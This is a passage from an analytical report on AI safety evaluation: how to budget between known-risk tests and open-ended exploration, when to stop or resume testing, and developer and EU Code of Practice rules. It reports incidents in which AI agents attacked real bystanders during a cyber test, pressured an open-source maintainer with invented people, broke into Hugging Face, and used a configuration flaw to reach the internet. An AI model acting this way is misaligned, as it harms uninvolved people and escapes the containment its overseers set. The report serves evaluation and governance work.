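None of these discoveries clearly came from a planned search for unknown dangers. This may understate the value of exploration, because when it works, the developer fixes the problem before release and the public may never hear of it. There was also some warning of the cyber cases. Anthropic's simulations had already shown that models would deceive and harm people to reach a goal. Evaluators could have concluded that an agent with a hard task and an open internet connection needed close monitoring, but the simulations were artificial enough to be easy to discount.

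### 122 runs at AISI

The AISI case is the best documented. In July 2026 the institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the models internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions, spread across ten of the runs, that agents aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused.

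The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's security team noticed it because a general alarm flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the test for this sort of behaviour. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

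Misbehaviour in ten of 122 runs does not mean that an agent has an 8% chance of misbehaving. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the models what was off limits. It wrote in its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that the need to tell them "was not clear in advance", which makes this an example of an unlisted danger.

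Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to make the developers' products look powerful. This is hard to believe of AISI, which doesn't sell models and had to publish an embarrassing account of its own precautions.

In an October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the original run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the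 attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. These percentages apply only to runs that have already reached that point, and most runs never do.

So a test of a listed danger, hacking ability, exposed an unlisted one, an agent's willingness to attack bystanders to finish its task. AISI then turned this discovery into a repeatable test. By the end of September, about two months after the discovery, it had run the same kind of simulations on the newly released GPT-6 Astra and found that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

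The test also put members of the public at risk and led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work, after restricting internet access, adding monitoring during tests, and reassessing how it designs evaluations. At the rate AISI had estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by about a third in two months. Anthropic stopped outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, and moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

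Evaluators deciding whether to run another realistic test should therefore consider the chance of a long interruption. This applies to exploration too, perhaps even more, because people who don't know what they are looking for can't list in advance everything the model mustn't do.

### The case against exploration

One objection to open-ended exploration is that most of its findings are trivial. Few of the 157,308 breaks in Gray Swan's competition are likely to have told a developer anything new, and someone has to sort them. Automated scoring reduces that work, but it brings back the original problem, because a scoring model is built to detect the kinds of trouble its designers described. OpenAI's monitors, for example, check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get round safeguards, so they would not flag a model that flattered its users. One remedy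 is to have people read a random sample of the transcripts that scored as harmless. If 300 of them contain nothing interesting, probably fewer than about 1% of the rest contain anything interesting, by the same rule that applies to repeated failures on a test.

Another complaint is that exploration has no natural end, since no amount of searching can show that nothing is left to find. Tests for listed dangers can in principle show that a model is below a threshold, but they have a milder version of the same problem when better elicitation might still raise the score. A company can give a search a fixed budget and stop early if several weeks pass without a serious new category of danger. It should start again when the model, its tools or the length of its tasks changes substantially, because the earlier count of new categories no longer applies.

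The strongest objection to open-ended exploration is that its findings may lead to nothing. Unlike a crossed threshold, a tester's report that the model seems strangely eager to please usually triggers no particular safeguard, and the release date is close. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI committed to blocking releases based on this kind of evidence, even when its other measures looked good. A company could go further by naming a person who can delay a release for a week because of an unlisted finding, and who must explain in writing any decision to go ahead. Without an arrangement like this, exploration does little for the release decision even if it finds a lot, although it can still supply ideas for later tests.

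Before starting a new search, evaluators can look through transcripts of tests they have already run. AISI did its 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, but the most important result was what the agents did during the runs, which a success rate doesn't capture. The institute is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

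## Dividing a testing budget between known and unknown dangers

Someone with a fixed testing budget should spend the next dollar where they expect it to improve a decision most, which may not be on the most serious threat. A city may fear earthquakes far more than house fires, but if it has already strengthened its buildings, spending its next million on smoke alarms may save more lives. Similarly, a pandemic would be far worse than a flattering chatbot, but a first search for unlisted problems can still be a better use of money than a fifth biology quiz. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management helps organisations allocate resources by ranking their efforts to reduce risk. An organisation can easily rank the risks instead and believe it has ranked the efforts.

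### A $4 million example

Suppose an evaluator has $4 million for the next round of testing, and changing a decision is worth $50 million on average. The novice trial costs what Active Site's did, and the other figures are invented. A real evaluator could estimate the chance that a test will change a decision with the earlier calculation for a single test, or more roughly from its own records. If 2 of its last 20 cyber tests changed a decision, 10% is a reasonable first estimate for the next one.

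| Option | Cost | Chance of changing a decision | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning saturated tests | $0.2 million | 0.1% | $0.05 million | $0.25 |
| Harder cyber test | $1 million | 10% | $5 million | $5.00 |
| Novice trial | $1.9 million | 8% | $4 million | $2.11 |
| Expert trial | $3 million | 15% | $7.5 million | $2.50 |
| Exploration | $1 million | Unknown (q) | $50 million × q | $50 × q |

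Rerunning the saturated tests loses money. The cyber test and the expert trial use the whole budget and yield $12.5 million. The cyber test, the novice trial and exploration cost $3.9 million and yield $9 million plus $50 million × q. The second plan is better if q is above 7%, because exploration then adds more than $3.5 million.

Both plans include the cyber test, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The evaluator gives up the expert trial's 15% chance in exchange for the novice trial's 8% plus q, so the plans break even when q is 7%. Valuing a changed decision at $500 million instead of $50 million wouldn't affect the choice either, as long as the value is the same for every test.

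Exploration returns more per dollar than the expert trial once q passes only 5%. But the evaluator can't fund just part of a test as large as the expert trial. To pay for exploration, it must cancel the whole trial and put most of the money into a novice trial, which has a lower return.

### What would reverse the choice

The table below changes one input at a time. Exploration always needs at least a 2% chance, because otherwise its expected benefit would be less than the $1 million it costs.

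| Change to the example | Chance that exploration needs | Best plan that includes exploration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | Cyber test, novice trial, exploration |
| Expert trial has an 8% chance, or costs $3.5 million | 2% | Cyber test, novice trial, exploration |
| Cyber test has a 2% chance | 2% | Expert trial, exploration |
| Novice trial has a 2% chance | 10% | Expert trial, exploration |
| Exploration costs $1.5 million | 15% | Cyber test, exploration |
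| Decisions changed by exploration are worth $20 million | 17.5% | Cyber test, novice trial, exploration |
| Budget is $5 million | 2% | Cyber test, expert trial, exploration |

The estimates for the expert trial need the most scrutiny, because no published trial provides a basis for estimating its cost or its chance of changing a decision. That chance could easily fall to 8% if the trial would finish too late for the release. A cost overrun of $500,000 would have the same effect on the choice, because the budget would no longer cover both the trial and the cyber test. The novice trial's chance of changing a decision could be as low as 2% for a developer that already applies the safeguards a bad result would call for.

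The evaluator can estimate q by multiplying the chance that a search finds something serious by the chance that the company acts on it. In the invented search from the previous section, about 12 categories were still unseen and one category in 40 was serious. Suppose $1 million pays for another 100 findings. Those findings would have about a 14% chance of including a serious new category. If the company would act on half of such discoveries, q is about 7%, and the two plans are equally good. If the company gave someone the power to delay a release over an unlisted danger, q could approach 14%. Giving someone that power costs very little, so a company should probably do it before paying for a longer search.

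### What the calculation leaves out

An average of $50 million may be too low if exploration occasionally leads to a decision that prevents a catastrophe. If one in a hundred of the decisions that exploration changes would avert $10 billion of harm, their average value is about $150 million, and exploration needs only a 2.3% chance of changing a decision. But the expert trial concerns catastrophes too, and counting extreme harm for only one option can make almost any option look better. If the trial's changed decisions are also worth $150 million, the evaluator should keep the trial and replace the cyber test with exploration when q is above 3.3%.

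Staff are also harder to reassign than money. Cancelling the expert trial would free $3 million in the budget, but the virologists who would have run it can't build a simulated network. For the next few months, the evaluator may have to treat each team as a separate budget and move only computing and outside contracts between them. Over a year or two it can hire different people, although it may struggle to rebuild a trial team it has let go.

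The calculation also undervalues an unbroken series of results. Rerunning a saturated test rarely changes this month's decision, but it can help track open-weight models. If a company withdraws an old model before anyone has tested it, the gap in the record may be permanent. Running a small fixed sample of tasks once on each model would preserve most of this benefit for much less than $0.2 million.

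Testing can also cause harm. The models that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test had what OpenAI calls "reduced cyber refusals", a normal condition for measuring hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that, after the break-in, many of the company's cyber research workloads would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. In September, a model in training used a configuration flaw to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

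If the harder cyber test has a 2% chance of causing an incident that costs $100 million, its expected benefit falls from $5 million to $3 million. Exploration then needs only a 6% chance of success, and it should replace the cyber test instead of the expert trial. But exploration with capable agents carries a similar risk, so the evaluator should make the same deduction for both.

Finally, the person who declares testing finished may gain from the release. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A developer that wants a shorter review can conveniently cite diminishing returns, whether or not testing has reached them. People who sell or run tests have the opposite incentive, and they can always propose another test.

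Outsiders can check both sides if they have access. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the transparency of Anthropic's Risk Reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. That could help, but checking safeguards is different from judging whether the company has tested enough for dangerous capabilities. A company can make that easier to judge by publishing its stopping rule before the tests begin.

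### Reserving a share for exploration

Evaluators tend to favor other tests over exploration when setting budgets because they have estimates of those tests' benefits but not of exploration's. One remedy is to reserve a minimum for exploration, such as $1 million of the $4 million, regardless of the other tests' expected benefits. If q turned out to be zero, the evaluator would lose $3.5 million in expected benefit by reserving that money.

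A reserve may be worthwhile even when exploration looks slightly worse than the alternatives, because exploration also provides information about q. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 75% chance that q is 1% and a 25% chance that it is 20%. The average is 5.75%, so exploration falls short by about $0.6 million in a single year. But if that year revealed the true value, the evaluator could stop if q was 1% and continue if it was 20%. Over two years, this strategy would be worth about $1 million more than never exploring.

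One year is unlikely to settle the question. Even if q were 20%, there would be an 80% chance that the first year's search changed no decision. The evaluator would need to judge the search by things that happen more often, such as finding a serious new category of danger or turning a discovery into a regular test.

There are also good arguments against a fixed share. Staff may relabel ordinary red-teaming as exploration to use up the money. A quarter of a small budget may fund too little searching to be useful, while a quarter of a large one may be more than the available experts can spend well. Anthropic's earlier policy had a comparable rule for elicitation, prescribing 1% of computing for it. In October 2024, the company replaced this and other specific requirements with more general ones, including matching the effort it expects from adversaries, after finding that specific methods could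 become outdated.

The weakness of general requirements is that a company can more easily claim to have met them. A temporary reserve seems a reasonable compromise. An evaluator could protect the $1 million for two years, have someone outside the exploration team review the team's findings, and then make exploration compete with the other tests for funding.

### Developers' rules for testing again

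Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of with each release. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model it uses only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than before. It can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

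The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after six months of improvements to a model after its initial training. The current triggers depend more on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as "significantly" more capable. But a fixed schedule can take up effort that would otherwise have produced a better test, as Anthropic found when it tested every three months.

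OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Wider access can therefore prompt a new assessment even if the model hasn't become more capable. The dangers the company lists also depend on whom the list is for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses regulatory obligations, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category.

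### The European rules

The European Union's rules are more detailed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

A company that signs the Code must do a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must also run lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies, such as when the model reaches a certain amount of training or becomes available to a wider group of users. It doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

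The company must do another full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a larger computing budget for each task, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. A major improvement in testing methods, such as a better way of eliciting capabilities, can also be enough, even if the model hasn't changed. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers reassessment, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

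For its most capable models, the company must also update its report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

Every assessment must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other dangers. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on incidents and information from regulators, and then decides which ones the model poses.

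The Code also requires "open-ended testing", partly to find unexpected behaviour, but sets no minimum share of the budget for it. Under the Code, this testing should improve the company's understanding of each risk it has already identified. A company could therefore do plenty of open-ended work on cyberattacks and biology without separately searching for dangers outside its list. The requirement guarantees some exploration, but perhaps not the kind that the $1 million in the example would buy.

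A company can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
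- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on all relevant lightweight benchmarks. The company can disregard small improvements that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

If the model qualifies, the company does not need independent external evaluations for that risk. A model that qualifies for every identified risk is also exempt from the six-monthly updates, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exemption from publishing summaries.

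This is sensible when the new model is weaker, but two models can get equal scores because the benchmark is saturated. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks and a safety margin, which should exclude the worst cases if regulators insist on both requirements. A company that wants to use the exemption should show that its benchmark can distinguish the reference model from one known to be more capable.

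A company can also keep the exemption after the evidence for it no longer holds. If the reference model loses its status, Samwald and colleagues give the company up to six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That delay matters much more for an open-weight model, because the company can no longer tighten its safeguards.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose matching the depth of outside testing to how much a model has changed. For a minor update, outside testers might only query the model. They would get limited access to its internal workings for a large jump in capability, and full access, including the ability to retrain it, for a step change. Charnock and colleagues also recommend full access when a release decision depends on the results, which fits the rule of spending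 most where a result could change a decision.

Outside testers also need time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release, so a company might save the full 20 days for models that have changed substantially.

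### Signs to stop, continue, change or resume

Someone other than the person responsible for the release date should apply these signs, and should record which one justified the decision.

Stop a test when:

- Every result that the decision-maker would believe leads to the same decision.
- The test costs more than even a perfect answer would be worth.
- The result will arrive too late to affect this decision or a later one.
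- The model is clearly over the threshold, and the test can't help with the next threshold or with the safeguards.

Continue when:

- The score is close to the threshold, and more runs could show which side the model is on.
- The score is still rising with effort that a realistic attacker could afford.
- One more run wouldn't change the decision, but several together could, at a price worth paying.
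- Exploration is still finding serious new categories, and someone has the power to act on them.

Change the instrument when:

- Older models that nobody considers dangerous score about as well as the new one.
- The conclusion depends on how the evaluators count cheating.
- The model seems to recognise the test, or the same flaw could affect every run.
- The test measures knowledge, but the dispute is about whether people can use that knowledge.
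- Several weeks of exploration have found nothing new with one method, and nobody has tried another.

Resume when:

- A new model is substantially more capable, or an existing one gets new tools, longer tasks or many more users.
- A better elicitation method appears, or computing becomes much cheaper.
- The model, or a similar one, causes a serious incident or nearly does.
- Someone steals the model, or people find a reliable way past its safeguards.
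- The developer changes the threshold, or a reference model turns out to be less safe than it seemed.
- The evaluators stopped because the test was unsafe, and they have since shown that they can contain it.
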